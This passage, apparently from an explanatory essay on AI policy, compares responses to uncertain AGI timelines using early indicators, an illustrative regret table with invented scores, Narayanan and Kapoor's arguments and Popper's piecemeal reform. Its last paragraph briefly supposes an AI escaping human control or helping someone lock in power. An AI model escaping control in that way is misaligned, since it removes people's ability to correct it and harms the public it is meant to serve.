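Planners can also agree on early indicators and how they will respond to them. A government might decide now to impose a waiting period on new models if inspectors find that AI has doubled the pace of research at any company for six months. To answer Narayanan and Kapoor, it would need separate indicators for ability, reliability and use, such as how many hospitals let AI act without a doctor's approval. Indicators work badly if change comes faster than governments can respond, and they can't detect dangers that nobody thought to measure.

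Some policies are reasonable on almost any timeline. One way to find them is to compare how much each policy would make us regret our choice. The scores in this example, from 0 to 10, are invented:

| Policy | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2036 | AGI in 2056 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt frontier training now | 8 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Build inspections and defences | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Wait for clearer evidence | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

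Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same column. If AGI arrives in 2028, waiting scores 0 and halting scores 8, so waiting has a regret of 8. Setting up inspections and defences has low regret in every column, and we can see this without assigning a probability to any date.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Popper's answer to an unknowable future was similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended harm, and correct their mistakes.

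Probabilities still matter for choices with large downsides. Someone who gives 2028 a 60% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other dates would expect a score of 6.0 from halting and 5.6 from inspections and defences, so she should prefer the halt even though it could lead to more regret. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI are "too unreliable to inform policy", to quote an essay title from their list *At a glance*. But a government that ignores such probabilities still has to decide whether a halt is worth its downsides, and any decision implies some view of the danger.

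Correcting mistakes one at a time also requires that people can still correct them. They can with most regulations, and with AI that spreads as slowly as electricity did, but they could not if an AI escaped human control or helped somebody lock in their power. A government that fears either outcome therefore has to decide what to do before it has the evidence it would like.
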